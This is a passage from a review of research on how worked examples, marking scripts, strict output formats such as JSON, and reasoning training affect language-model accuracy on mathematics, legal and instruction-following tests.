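There is good evidence for the claim about form in classification, and some in the summaries that Long and colleagues studied. The claim fails for formats such as legal citations, where the correct form depends on the facts of each source. Several methods can, as a matter of logic, fit the same essays and then disagree, but nobody has measured how often this happens with real exam questions.

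Much also depends on which examples the prompt contains. A single correctly decided case of entry at 20:40 in the dark would distinguish the two ways of judging. So would a sample answer that gives its reason, such as that 23:00 is later than 21:00. The argument is therefore strongest for examples that contain only verdicts, and weaker for bar exam essays, which contain a great deal of reasoning.

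The conclusion about legal essays is an inference, and the Japanese results are consistent with it but too few to confirm it. Bertsch and colleagues found large gains, which show that examples can improve substance when many of them closely match the question. This is weaker evidence against a conclusion about only three or four essays.

A more serious objection is that the routine of comparing each element's definition with the facts also recurs from essay to essay, whether the subject is burglary or fraud. A model could pick up this routine from a few essays as easily as it picks up the headings. The Chain of Logic prompt raised accuracy with a worked example of a different rule, which suggests that this can happen. Even without learning the routine, a model that has read both careful and careless legal writing in training may continue in the careful manner when the prompt contains a few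 careful essays. Its application of rules to facts would then improve through task recognition alone.

If this objection is right, the argument holds only for the judgement a model makes when it compares the facts with the definition of an element. A sample essay on burglary can show the model that it must make this comparison for every element, but not whether someone who moves to Denver for a two-year course, with no plan to leave afterwards, intends to stay there "indefinitely".

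An experiment could test how far the objection applies. Lawyers would write three versions of the same sample essays, with identical headings. The first would apply the law correctly, the second would compare facts with definitions but draw the wrong conclusions, and the third would state each result without any comparison. Researchers have done something similar in mathematics with faulty reasoning steps. If all three versions led to equally good application of the law in new essays, the models would be taking only the form from the examples. If only the third version led to worse application, they would also be taking the method, but not the individual judgements.

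## Mathematics problems: faulty worked examples and a faulty marking script

Two research groups wrote worked examples with faulty reasoning and tested whether models could still solve new problems after reading them. Models from 2022 still got most of the benefit that correct examples gave. Many later models gain almost nothing from worked examples in mathematics, provided the marking script reads their answers correctly.

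### Right answers from wrong working

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, altered the eight arithmetic examples that Wei and colleagues had used to introduce chain-of-thought prompting. They kept the opening of each solution, which repeats facts from the question, and rewrote the rest so that it no longer led to the answer. Seven of the eight final answers stayed correct. One question asks how many chocolates Leah and her sister have left if they start with 32 and 42 and eat 35.

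| Part of the example | Valid version | Invalid version |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Leah had 32 and her sister had 42. | Leah had 32 and her sister had 42. |
| First step | Together they had 32 + 42 = 74. | The sister had 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah. |
| Second step | After eating 35, they had 74 − 35 = 39. | 10 + 35 = 45, so after eating 35 they had 45 − 6 = 39. |
| Answer | 39 | 39 |

The first step of the invalid version is true but useless, and the 6 in the second comes from nowhere.

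Wang and colleagues tested OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on 800 mathematical word problems from GSM8K. It solved 15.4% when the examples gave only answers, 48.5% when they included valid working, and 39.5% when the working was invalid. The paper describes the score with invalid working as more than 80% of the score with valid working. But some of that score didn't depend on the working at all. Compared with answer-only examples, invalid working produced about 73% of the improvement that valid working did (24.1 of 33.1 points).

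The nine-point loss is unlikely to be due to chance. On 196 problems, only one of the two prompts led to a correct answer, and on 134 of those it was the prompt with valid examples. A rough 95% interval for the loss, calculated from those counts, is 6 to 12 points. Correct reasoning in the examples therefore mattered, though less than including some reasoning at all.

The same experiment on 125 factual questions gave a similar result. Each question requires connecting two facts, such as who Dambar Shah's child was and who that child's child was. One invalid example goes from Dambar Shah to his kingdom, then to the kingdom's founder, and then to the founder's child, but gives that child the correct grandchild's name. Scores for overlap with the right answer were 20.6 when the examples gave only answers, 45.2 when they included valid reasoning and 39.4 when the reasoning was invalid. With so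 few questions, chance could explain the difference between valid and invalid reasoning.

When text-davinci-002 reached a correct answer after reading invalid examples, its own working was almost always sound. It wrote out steps as the examples did, but did not repeat their faulty logic. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had largely learned to reason during training, and that the examples mainly showed it what kind of output to produce.

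The faults in the examples may also have been hard to copy, because the eight solutions share no single wrong method. One multiplies where it should add and then subtracts 1, and another divides by a number of workers that the question never mentions. Examples that all make the same mistake could do more damage, as flipped labels did in some of the classification tests. A set of sample essays that always used darkness to decide whether it was night would have this kind of consistent fault.

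### Relevant steps in the right order

Wang and colleagues also damaged the valid examples in other ways. In one version they shuffled the numbers and phrases, so that Leah and her sister ate the chocolates before the solution gave the number they had. In another they replaced the working with steps about something else, so that the solution to the chocolate question worked out how much longer Patricia had to grow her hair before donating some of it. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

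| Model | Answer only | Valid | Invalid | Out of order | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4% | 48.5% | 39.5% | 23.1% | 11.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.2% | 54.5% | 51.5% | 31.0% | 16.2% |
| PaLM | 15.0% | 37.0% | 31.8% | 24.1% | 16.4% |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8% | 63.8% | 64.4% | 64.2% | 64.5% |

For the first three models, irrelevant working removed nearly all of the benefit, or more than all of it, and disordered working removed more than half. After irrelevant examples, text-davinci-002 often wrote irrelevant solutions. In 15 of 20 outputs that the researchers read, the solution was about something other than the question, sometimes cats and dogs or bus passengers. The irrelevant examples also gave wrong final answers, because the researchers had changed the numbers, so the drop reflects both the irrelevant working and the wrong answers.

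The models in these experiments picked up a way of working from the examples, which was to start from the facts in the question and build on them one step at a time. That is more than a format, because staying on the question is part of substance, and the order of steps is partly form and partly substance. In the three-way test of sample essays proposed earlier, this result resembles the outcome in which a model picks up the method of comparing facts with definitions but not the individual judgements.

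Flan-PaLM is a version of Google's PaLM already trained on step-by-step solutions to problems of this type. None of the damage to the worked examples affected it noticeably, but it still did far worse when the examples showed only answers. The examples had to include some working to prompt the model to write out its own, though even irrelevant working was enough.

### Harder tasks and faulty published examples

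Grade-school arithmetic might be too easy a test, since a model that can already do it can answer correctly despite faulty examples. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, repeated the experiment on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which earlier language models had done worse than the average human. They used one model, OpenAI's Codex, with three examples per task.

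One task is to evaluate a logical expression such as "not (not not True)". The valid example simplifies "not not True" to True, so the whole expression is False. The invalid example reduces the expression to "not True" because English supposedly does not permit multiple negatives, and also arrives at False.

Average accuracy was highest with valid examples, slightly lower with invalid ones, and lowest with examples that gave only answers. Codex gave a usable answer under every prompt on almost all the tasks, so missing answers can't explain the ranking. The ranking varied a good deal from task to task.

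While preparing the prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues found mistakes in at least three of the supposedly valid examples that earlier researchers had published. Nobody had noticed them, presumably because the examples worked. In one, −41 × −3 became −61 × −3 halfway through, but the solution still gave 123, the answer to the original multiplication. Another put a walker at the wrong coordinates. The third misspelt a name, which is not a logical error.

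*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) had earlier reported evidence for the same conclusion. A model read worked examples of common-sense questions and then had to solve arithmetic problems. The examples helped considerably when both sets of questions were multiple choice, and much less when the arithmetic problems required a number as the answer. In both cases, the model did better when it was given no examples but was told to think step by step.

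All these models are obsolete, and the experiments now matter mainly as history. They show why researchers began to suspect that worked examples had a simpler effect than teaching the model.

### The last number in the answer

A marking script has to find the answer in a model's output before comparing it with the right one. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (first posted June 2025, last revised January 2026) found that common scripts sometimes picked out the wrong number, which made worked examples look useful.

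The researchers told every model to reason step by step and to put its final answer in a box, using a standard typesetting command. Two widely used evaluation programs, OpenCompass and Open-Instruct, ignore the box when they mark GSM8K answers and take the last number in the output. In one case, a model correctly calculated that a hiker had to walk at a speed of 6 and boxed that answer. The script recorded 12, which appeared later in the output, and marked the answer wrong.

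The usual worked examples end with a sentence such as "So the answer is 6". When a model imitates this ending, the script finds the right number. Without examples, a model may lose the mark because it adds a remark after its boxed answer.

The researchers rewrote the script to read the number in the box. The table shows how this affected the scores of the instruction-trained and base versions of Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba. MATH is a set of 5,000 high-school competition problems.

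| Test | Prompt and marking | Instruction-trained | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Eight examples | 95.75% | 90.52% |
| GSM8K | No examples, last number | 91.58% | 84.69% |
| GSM8K | No examples, number in the box | 95.83% | 90.27% |
| MATH | Eight examples | 81.30% | 75.82% |
| MATH | No examples | 81.64% | 70.60% |

With the old script, examples seemed to raise the instruction-trained model's score on GSM8K by about four points. The new script marked as correct 56 more of the 1,319 answers the model had written without examples, which put the zero-shot prompt ahead by one problem.

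The base model is an exception on MATH, where it solved about 260 more problems with examples. Base models in these experiments tended to repeat themselves or add questions nobody had asked, so better-formed answers may account for some of that gain as well.

The researchers then tried seven ways of choosing the eight examples, including picking the most complex solutions and picking the problems most similar to the new one. With the corrected marking, most recent models did as well or better with no examples at all. Examples occasionally raised scores on GSM8K by around 0.2 points, or about three problems.

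### Readable answers and right answers

As with the bar exam tests that reject answers in the wrong format, the score is roughly a product:

measured accuracy ≈ share of readable answers × accuracy among readable answers

Suppose a script can read 70% of a model's answers and 80% of those are right. The measured accuracy is 0.70 × 0.80, or 56%. If examples raise the share the script can read to 98% but the model reasons only as well as before, the measured accuracy rises to 0.98 × 0.80, or about 78%.

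The problem was much milder for the instruction-trained Qwen model. The old script credited 1,208 of the 1,264 answers that the new one accepts, or about 96%. But when scores are close to the maximum, a few misread answers can decide which prompt looks better.

The formula is approximate for two reasons. First, a script that misreads an answer may still record the right one by chance, which is unlikely with numbers but common when there are only two labels. Second, the answers that become readable may not be typical. If the 28 extra answers out of 100 came from long solutions to hard problems, and only half of them were right, the score would rise from 56% to 70%, while accuracy among readable answers would fall from 80% to about 71%. The model would appear to reason worse, although none of its judgements had changed. Marking the same outputs again with a better script, as was done for Qwen,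 avoids this error.

Examples can also make answers harder to read. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* includes results on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The table shows scores on the LSAT's logical reasoning questions, which ask candidates to analyse short arguments.

| Model | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.7% | 8.6% |
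| Qwen2.5-72B | 84.7% | 41.6% |

The questions have five options, so random guessing would score about 20%. A model that scores 8.6% is probably not choosing an answer at all on most questions. The researchers report that examples led to repetitive and illogical output, especially from the smaller models. If the largest model's judgement stayed the same, the drop in its score would mean that only about half of its answers were still usable. On this test, then, examples badly damaged format compliance, which they are supposed to improve.

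### Masked, scrambled and improved examples

To find out which part of an example helped, the researchers replaced more and more of it with the letters "xxx". They masked the question first, then the working as well, and finally the closing phrase that introduces the answer. Scores on GSM8K fell at each stage and, with everything masked, returned to the level of the zero-shot prompt.

The researchers take this as confirmation that examples guide format. The experiment supports that claim less than it could have, because they ran it with the old marking script, so a lower score might mean that fewer answers ended in the right number or that the model reasoned worse. The closing phrase contains no mathematics but helped even on its own, which does suggest that examples guide format.

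In a second experiment, the researchers damaged only the solutions, by replacing half of the words, replacing every word, or putting all the words in random order. Three sizes of Qwen2.5 usually scored about as well as with intact examples, and the largest sometimes did slightly better with half the words replaced. In 2022, putting the steps out of order had halved text-davinci-002's accuracy.

This result shows that the newer models could tolerate nonsense in their prompts. It is weaker evidence against using examples than it seems, because scrambling examples can't remove a benefit if intact examples don't provide one.

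Perhaps the usual examples are too easy for a strong model. The solutions that Wei and colleagues wrote are two or three sentences long, and a current model writes more than that unprompted. The researchers therefore tried solutions written by two stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In its solution to a question about a jigsaw puzzle, DeepSeek-R1 checks that it has read the problem correctly and confirms each rate before going on.

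These examples generally worked better than the ordinary ones. In a few cases they also outperformed the zero-shot prompt, as when Qwen2.5-72B was given six solutions by Qwen2.5-Max before being tested on MATH. But the gains were small and inconsistent, and the models did not start checking their own work as DeepSeek-R1 does. The quality of the reasoning in the examples therefore made some difference, but even well-reasoned examples seldom produced better results than no examples.

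The researchers go further and argue that strong models ignore examples. They looked at attention weights, which determine how much each new token draws on earlier ones, and found low values for the examples. Another of their results is hard to reconcile with this. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B made 183 errors without examples and 182 with eight, but it got only 91 problems wrong both times. The examples therefore changed the outcome on 183 problems, about one in seven, fixing 92 errors and introducing 91. Any extra text in the prompt might have had the same effect, but the model was not ignoring the examples.

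### Models that still gained

Some models still improved with examples under the corrected marking, including Llama-3.2-1B, a very small recent model, and two older ones with seven billion weights, Llama 2 and Qwen-7B. The researchers attribute these gains to better reasoning, since the script could now read the answers. The examples supplied intermediate steps that the models had trouble producing alone.

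Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without examples, although it has about a fifth as many weights as the older models that needed them, so size does not explain the difference. Its training probably included far more step-by-step mathematics than theirs.

The conclusion that examples do not help strong models is partly true by definition, because a model counts as strong in this study if it does better without examples than with them. The finding is that most of the recent models tested did better without examples and several older ones did not. This is useful to know, but it gives no independent way to predict whether a given model will benefit from examples, so a law office would have to try both prompts.

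### Easy problems with one-number answers

The zero-shot score of 95.83% on GSM8K leaves only 55 wrong answers that examples could correct, and some of those problems may have faulty reference answers. The score on MATH is about 82%, which leaves more room for improvement. But the Qwen2.5 models date from 2024, and both tests would probably be easy for today's leading models. A test that is easy for a model can't show whether examples would help it with harder problems.

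High scores might also come from memory, because training data contains many similar problems. Researchers have tested this by altering well-known problems, for instance by adding an irrelevant detail, and found large drops in scores. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, reports a March 2026 repeat of one such test on Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the older GPT-4o. The drop was far smaller after excluding problems where the added detail could reasonably affect the answer. Those models had mostly interpreted ambiguous questions in a defensible way, which was marked as a failure to reason.

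The readability formula helps to explain results on short legal questions, such as the many unreadable outputs in Vaddi's contract test. Legal essays, unlike the mathematics problems, have no boxed answer or last number, and a professor can find the conclusion wherever the model has put it. The formula can't explain why Claude 3 Opus earned eight more marks with examples on the Japanese essays, because a person read every one.

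Models also know arithmetic thoroughly before they see any examples, but they may know little about a particular statute. When GPT-3 had to apply invented statutes, worked examples from the same statute helped a great deal. Examples could therefore help more with unfamiliar law than results from familiar mathematics suggest.

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) found that working step by step helps mainly with mathematical and symbolic problems, and that adding examples hardly changed which benchmarks benefited. The one exception was a puzzle called Team Allocation, where the instructions described a complicated final step and the examples made it clearer. Many legal tests have a similar final step that combines separate findings into a verdict.

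### Corrections in place of solutions

All the examples so far show a model how somebody else solved a problem. In *FLEx*, Avsian, Richardson and colleagues (2026) instead told models which mistakes those models tended to make.

The method has three stages. A program first sorts a model's errors on practice problems into groups and picks a typical one from each. A person then writes an explanation of the error and revises it until the model corrects its answer after reading it. Finally, GPT-4o mini condenses the explanations, between 4 and 11 for each model and test, into a list of advice. The list averages 162 tokens and goes at the top of every new prompt. The model never receives the original errors, so the method differs considerably from ordinary few-shot prompting.

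Avsian and colleagues tested eleven Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models. CounterBench consists of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, such as whether an event would still have happened without one of its causes. The table compares adding the advice to the prompt with adding nothing and with adding the most similar practice problem the model had solved correctly.

| Model | GSM8K: nothing extra | GSM8K: solved problem | GSM8K: advice | CounterBench: nothing extra | CounterBench: solved problem | CounterBench: advice |
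|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50.3% | 69.4% | 53.4% | 39.3% | 49.7% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.2% | 90.7% | 91.0% | 69.9% | 68.5% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 92.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 79.7% | 85.9% | 84.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.9% | 95.1% | 95.7% | 82.8% | 86.5% | 88.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 93.4% | 92.9% | 93.8% | 68.7% | 70.4% | 84.9% |

Across all eleven models, the advice raised accuracy by 1.5 points on GSM8K, which tests arithmetic, and by 8.7 points on CounterBench, which tests reasoning about cause and effect. A single ordinary solved problem raised it by 3.2 and 5.6 points, respectively. The solved problem's advantage in arithmetic came mostly from the smallest models.

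The 19-point gain for Qwen2.5-1.5B looks like another marking effect. In the tests with the corrected script, the same model did best on GSM8K without examples. Here the script marked an answer wrong unless it was inside special tags, and a solved problem showed the model the tags in use. The advice may also have improved readability, and the study does not report how many answers lacked tags.

The largest average gain from advice, 11.8 points, came on a third test, ReasonIF. It measures whether a model follows instructions about the form of its working, such as writing everything in capital letters. The study's headline figure, that the advice removed up to 83% of the remaining errors, comes from this test and is a strong result about format compliance.

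Still, the gains on CounterBench are hard to explain by format alone. When GPT-4o mini condensed correct solutions instead of the people's explanations, the average gain fell from 8.7 points to 0.3. The advice also includes substantive rules, for instance that removing one of two causes may not change the outcome when either is sufficient. Advice drawn from Qwen2.5-7B's errors on CounterBench also raised that model's score on a different test of causal reasoning, though only by 1.5 points.

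The published examples are less clear-cut than the averages. In one, a model correctly reasoned that an event would still occur but then answered "no". A reminder to match its answer to its reasoning would have fixed this. In another, a park contains 88 dogs, of which 12 are running and "half of them" are playing. The model took half of the 12 runners, while the official answer takes half of all 88. The explanation gave the model the reading used in the test. This teaches little about arithmetic, but in law, learning which reading of a phrase the court has adopted is part of the substance.

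The quality of the corrections also mattered. When GPT-4o mini wrote the explanations and nobody verified them, average accuracy on GSM8K fell by 8.3 points. Pasting in the people's verified explanations without condensing them lowered it by 6.0 points.

Japan's bar examiners already publish something similar in their remarks on each year's essays. The remarks describe candidates' mistakes, not a model's, but they may still be a source of advice. Qwen2.5-7B gained 8.1 points on CounterBench from advice based on its own errors. Advice based on another model's errors also helped for nine of the ten other models, by up to 6.7 points.

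## Strict output formats and reasoning models

Examples can make a model's answers tidier without making them more correct. Requiring a strict format might make them less correct. Training a model to reason might also make it worse at following instructions about format. Researchers have measured both losses, but each depends largely on the set-up.

### Losses under JSON

Software that calls a language model usually needs the output in a fixed structure, most commonly JSON, which puts each piece of information in a labelled field, such as {"reason": "74 − 35 = 39", "answer": 39}. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared requesting JSON in the prompt, enforcing it with the provider's "JSON mode", and having the model answer in prose and convert the answer to JSON in a second step. They tested five models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks, with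 up to nine wordings of each prompt.

The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K word problems when the prompt only asked for a format. The last column is the share of JSON answers that the marking program could not read.

| Model | Prose | JSON, any fields | JSON, prescribed fields | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.03% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% | 60.1% |
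| GPT-3.5 | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% | 22.8% |

Unreadable output probably explains most of Claude's collapse. If Claude had kept its 87% accuracy on the 40% of answers that the program could read, it would have scored about 35%. GPT-3.5 lost more than 25 points even though the program could read almost all of its answers, so the answers themselves got worse. Its score also varied widely with the wording of the prompt.

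On the classification tasks, JSON mode often did as well as prose or better. Gemini 1.5 Flash was better in JSON mode at choosing a patient's diagnosis from 49 diseases, perhaps because the format limited it to the permitted answers.

All these models are obsolete. The study still matters because it started a dispute about the cause of the losses.

### The order of the fields

One cause was the order of the fields. In another task, which involves joining the last letters of four names, every answer GPT-3.5 gave in JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field.

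A language model writes from left to right, so the order of the fields decides what it can use. Let x be the question, r the reasoning and v the verdict:

answer first: v ~ p(v | x), then r ~ p(r | x, v)

reasoning first: r ~ p(r | x), then v ~ p(v | x, r)

The sign ~ means that the model draws the item on the left from the probabilities on the right. In the burglary case, a model that must fill in "verdict" first can base it only on the question, including the fact that it was dark. It may write "guilty" and then produce a justification. If the reasoning comes first, the model may write that 20:40 is before 21:00, and the verdict can then depend on that sentence.

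Leaving out the reasoning has a similar effect. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested GPT-4o on 100 hard competition problems. The model solved 56.3% when it answered in prose, 17.0% when it answered in JSON with room only for the answer, and 58.7% when the JSON also had one field for reasoning.

A model asked to write a draft in the style of a German court, with the result first, might be somewhat less accurate for the same reason, unless it reasons before it starts the visible answer.

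### Unequal prompts

Kurt objected in *Say What You Mean* that Tam and colleagues had given the models different prompts for prose and for JSON. Kurt works for .txt, which makes tools for structured output, and so has an interest in the result. But Kurt cited a specific JSON-mode prompt for the last-letter task, which instructed Llama-3-8B that it "must use the tool" without describing a tool, mentioning JSON or naming the fields. Llama scored below 10% with JSON mode and around 70% in prose.

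Kurt wrote a new prompt that showed the fields and one solved example. Llama then got 73% of the 150 questions right without format enforcement and 77% with it. That six-question difference is too small to show that enforcement helps, but the two scores do show that the original result came largely from the prompt.

### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding enforces a format while the model writes. Before the model picks each token, a program works out which tokens could continue a valid output. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, which researchers call masking, and scales up the rest so that they add up to one:

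p′(t) = p(t) / Z if the format allows token t, and 0 otherwise

Here p(t) is the model's own probability for token t, and Z is the total probability of all the allowed tokens. Suppose a model has finished reasoning about the burglary and must fill in a verdict field that accepts only "guilty" or "not guilty". For simplicity, treat each answer as one token.

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed | After masking |
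|---|---|---|---|
| not guilty | 0.50 | Yes | 0.625 |
| guilty | 0.30 | Yes | 0.375 |
| it depends | 0.20 | No | 0 |

Z is 0.8. The correct verdict becomes more probable, but so does the wrong one. The ratio between them is still five to three, so the correct verdict is no more probable relative to the wrong one than it was before.

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the format allows the right answer, masking cannot make that answer less probable, because each step divides its probability by a number no greater than one. The proof does not cover masks on the reasoning itself, which can block good arguments as well as bad ones.

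### The request and the mask

A strict format could lower accuracy through the instruction in the prompt or through the mask that enforces it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the two effects separately for JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, testing ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles.

For the six open models, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and the mask lowered it by a further 1.6. The mask raised the share of outputs in the correct format from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not improve their substance. Accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% for free answers. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls the worrying outcome "wrong answer, valid schema", a phrase that also fits the tidy burglary answer.

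Marking errors had again exaggerated the loss. When Lee and colleagues marked the mathematics problems with an LLM judge instead of their answer-reading program, the average loss fell from 10.1 points to 6.6.

In other tests, masking accounted for more of the loss. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) reports that the format request alone lowered scores on a mathematics test by between 0.2 and 5.2 points, and attributes most of the loss to masking. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), masking lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.2 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3, while the effect of the request ranged from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 5.7. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), which tests the production of structured data, masking raised one weak model's score from 0% to 75% and lowered that of the much larger Hermes-4-405B from 92.5% to 35.0%.

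Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, found that masking matched or improved accuracy when they held the prompt and expected format constant. Part of this disagreement comes from scoring. Lee and colleagues gave credit for a right answer in the wrong format, but Nguyen and colleagues did not, even if the only fault was a code marker around valid JSON. Gemma 2 scored 86.7% on GSM8K in JSON with a mask and 0% without one, because the program could read only 0.2% of its unmasked answers. That gain matters to anyone who needs machine-readable output, but it isn't evidence of better arithmetic.

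The remaining differences seem to depend on the model and the grammar. GPT-5.4 nano performed well when asked for XML, but its mathematics score fell by 59 points when Lee and colleagues enforced the format. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The older GPT-5 nano did not have this problem with the same prompt.

### Running out of room

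Fan proposes that a format does harm when the task is already near the limit of the model's ability. The main evidence comes from Claude Haiku 4.5 on the hard competition problems. The JSON prompt required the model to restate the problem, list the known values, give an approach and check every step. The table shows the results as Fan raised the limit on answer length.

| Output | Limit in tokens | Accuracy | Answers cut off |
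|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 2,048 | 88.7% | 0% |
| JSON | 2,048 | 52.5% | 49% |
| JSON | 4,096 | 81.7% | 9% |
| JSON | 8,192 | 84.0% | 2% |

Most of the 36-point loss therefore came from answers that ran out of tokens. This helps reconcile Fan's result with that of Lee and colleagues, who allowed 8,192 tokens and found that the same model lost nothing under JSON.

GPT-4o-mini's results support Fan's theory better. Its score fell from 62.3% to 34.3% even though no answer reached the limit. When a single reasoning field replaced the long list, the model scored about as well as it did in prose, so the drop came from the elaborate form and not from JSON itself.

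Stronger models lost much less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 89% of the problems in both prose and JSON, though when Fan later repeated one of the JSON tests, its score dropped from 93% to about 60%. Fan blames a change in the provider's service, but nobody outside the company can check. On 133 AIME competition problems, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% in prose and 91.0% in JSON. It solved ten problems only in prose and three only in JSON, a difference that could be due to chance. With extended reasoning switched on, it scored 94.7% in JSON. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, asking for a format did not lower the scores of Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano on average. According to Fan, *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, by Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

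A strict format can also help. On 100 multiple-choice law questions, JSON output raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score by 15 points, while on physics questions it lowered the score by 13. Fan suggests that the JSON fields led the model to examine the legal options one by one but interfered with physics derivations. This was a single run, but it fits the Chain of Logic results, where a layout that separated the elements of a rule improved the verdicts.

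### Examples when the format is strict

If a strict format causes trouble, sample answers might reduce it by showing the model what to write. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on the last-letter task with six Qwen models, with their separate reasoning mode switched off. They extracted the answers in two ways, using a program that looked for a fixed pattern in the text and a second language model applied to the same text.

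| Model | Pattern, no examples | Pattern, four examples | Second model, no examples | Second model, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.6% | 55.0% | 60.7% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.1% | 75.5% | 57.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.8% | 72.7% | 69.4% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 22.4% | 58.7% | 62.9% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 81.6% | 82.0% | 84.1% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.9% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 88.7% |
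| Average | 53.2% | 72.0% | 70.2% | 73.2% |

The averages in the last row are calculated from the other figures. Examples seem to add almost 19 points when a program looks for the pattern, but only 3 when a second model reads the answers. About five-sixths of the apparent gain therefore came from making answers easier for the program to find. Nearly all of the remaining gain came from Qwen3-4B, which improved by 19 points even when the second model read its answers, so examples sometimes help with the task itself.

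Kurt found the same effect while repeating the experiment by Tam and colleagues. Their one example had two names, but the questions had four. After Kurt corrected the example, a strict program marked 65% of answers as right, up from 35% in the original data. Under a more forgiving program, the share rose only from 61% to 66%.

The full results of Lee and colleagues allow a rough test of how examples affect models that reason before answering, because they include prompts that describe the JSON fields with and without examples. Averaged over the six open models and three kinds of question, JSON without examples scored 4.7 points below free answers, and JSON with examples scored 5.8 points below. With the models' reasoning mode on, JSON scored above free answers, by 2.3 points without examples and 1.7 points with them. Examples made little difference on average, but on the science questions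 they lowered one reasoning model's score by 9 points and raised another's by nearly 8, which is a lot of variation for 198 questions.

The legal results for reasoning models are similarly mixed. Examples hardly changed o3's marks on the Japanese essays and made Qwen3-Thinking worse at labelling sentences from Texas opinions, but o3 did well with examples when translating tax cases into Prolog. A law office using such a model has good reason to try a plain description of the task and format first, and to add examples only if they improve results on its own documents.

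Examples can still help models follow instructions about form. In tests by Avsian and colleagues, one solved example raised compliance with instructions about the form of the working by 8.1 points on average, compared with the 3.2-point gain in arithmetic. The largest Qwen model, which already complied 87% of the time, did slightly worse with the example.

### Reasoning training and obedience

DeepSeek-AI had the opposite problem when it rewarded a model, R1-Zero, mainly for correct answers. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model improved greatly at competition mathematics but wrote text that was hard to read and mixed languages. To fix this, the company trained the next version on thousands of conversational examples and added further training for consistent language.

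*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning models follow simple instructions while solving mathematics problems. Each of the 420 prompts adds one to three instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas, answering in Chinese or ending with a certain phrase. The best of 23 models, Qwen3-14B, followed every instruction in only 50.7% of its answers. The instructions also lowered its accuracy on the problems from 71.4% to 64.3%.

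They then trained small models to reason and measured both abilities. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Followed every instruction | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Imitation of long solutions | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with a small reward for format | 14.5% | 24.8% |

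Reasoning training roughly halved compliance in the worst case, which is good evidence of a causal effect on this model. But its compliance was already very low before the training, and compliance fell by at most about three points in three other small models. The format reward restored most of the lost compliance but somewhat reduced mathematics performance. It did so even though it rewarded the model for marking off its reasoning, not for following the user's instructions.

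Length seems to be part of the reason. When Fu and colleagues trained another model with a limit of 1,000 tokens per answer, it followed every instruction 19.0% of the time and scored 28.7% in mathematics. With a limit of 8,000, the figures were 14.3% and 39.8%. Fu and colleagues suggest that a long chain of thought puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. Repeating the instruction at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 43.8% to 59.3%, but lowered its accuracy from 70.0% to 63.8%.

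Fu and colleagues conclude that more intelligent models often become less controllable. Across their 23 models, however, those that were better at math generally also followed instructions better. The correlation between accuracy without instructions and compliance, calculated from their results, is about 0.77. Training one model for reasoning alone can reduce its compliance, while a developer with more resources can improve both.

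Reasoning models follow format instructions much less often in their chain of thought than in their answers. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gave six open reasoning models 300 questions with an instruction about form. The models complied 57.3% of the time when the instruction applied to the answer, and 15.6% when it applied to the reasoning. None ever wrote its reasoning in JSON or in capital letters when told to. Further training on examples of compliant reasoning raised one model's compliance rate from 11% to 27%.

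This matters to anyone who wants to audit a chain of thought automatically. It matters less to a lawyer who reads only the final opinion, though a 57% compliance rate in the opinion would also be inconvenient. Kwon and colleagues left out closed models because the providers do not show the full reasoning. Neither study covers the leading models of late 2026, which may follow instructions far better.

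### Whether one causes the other to fall

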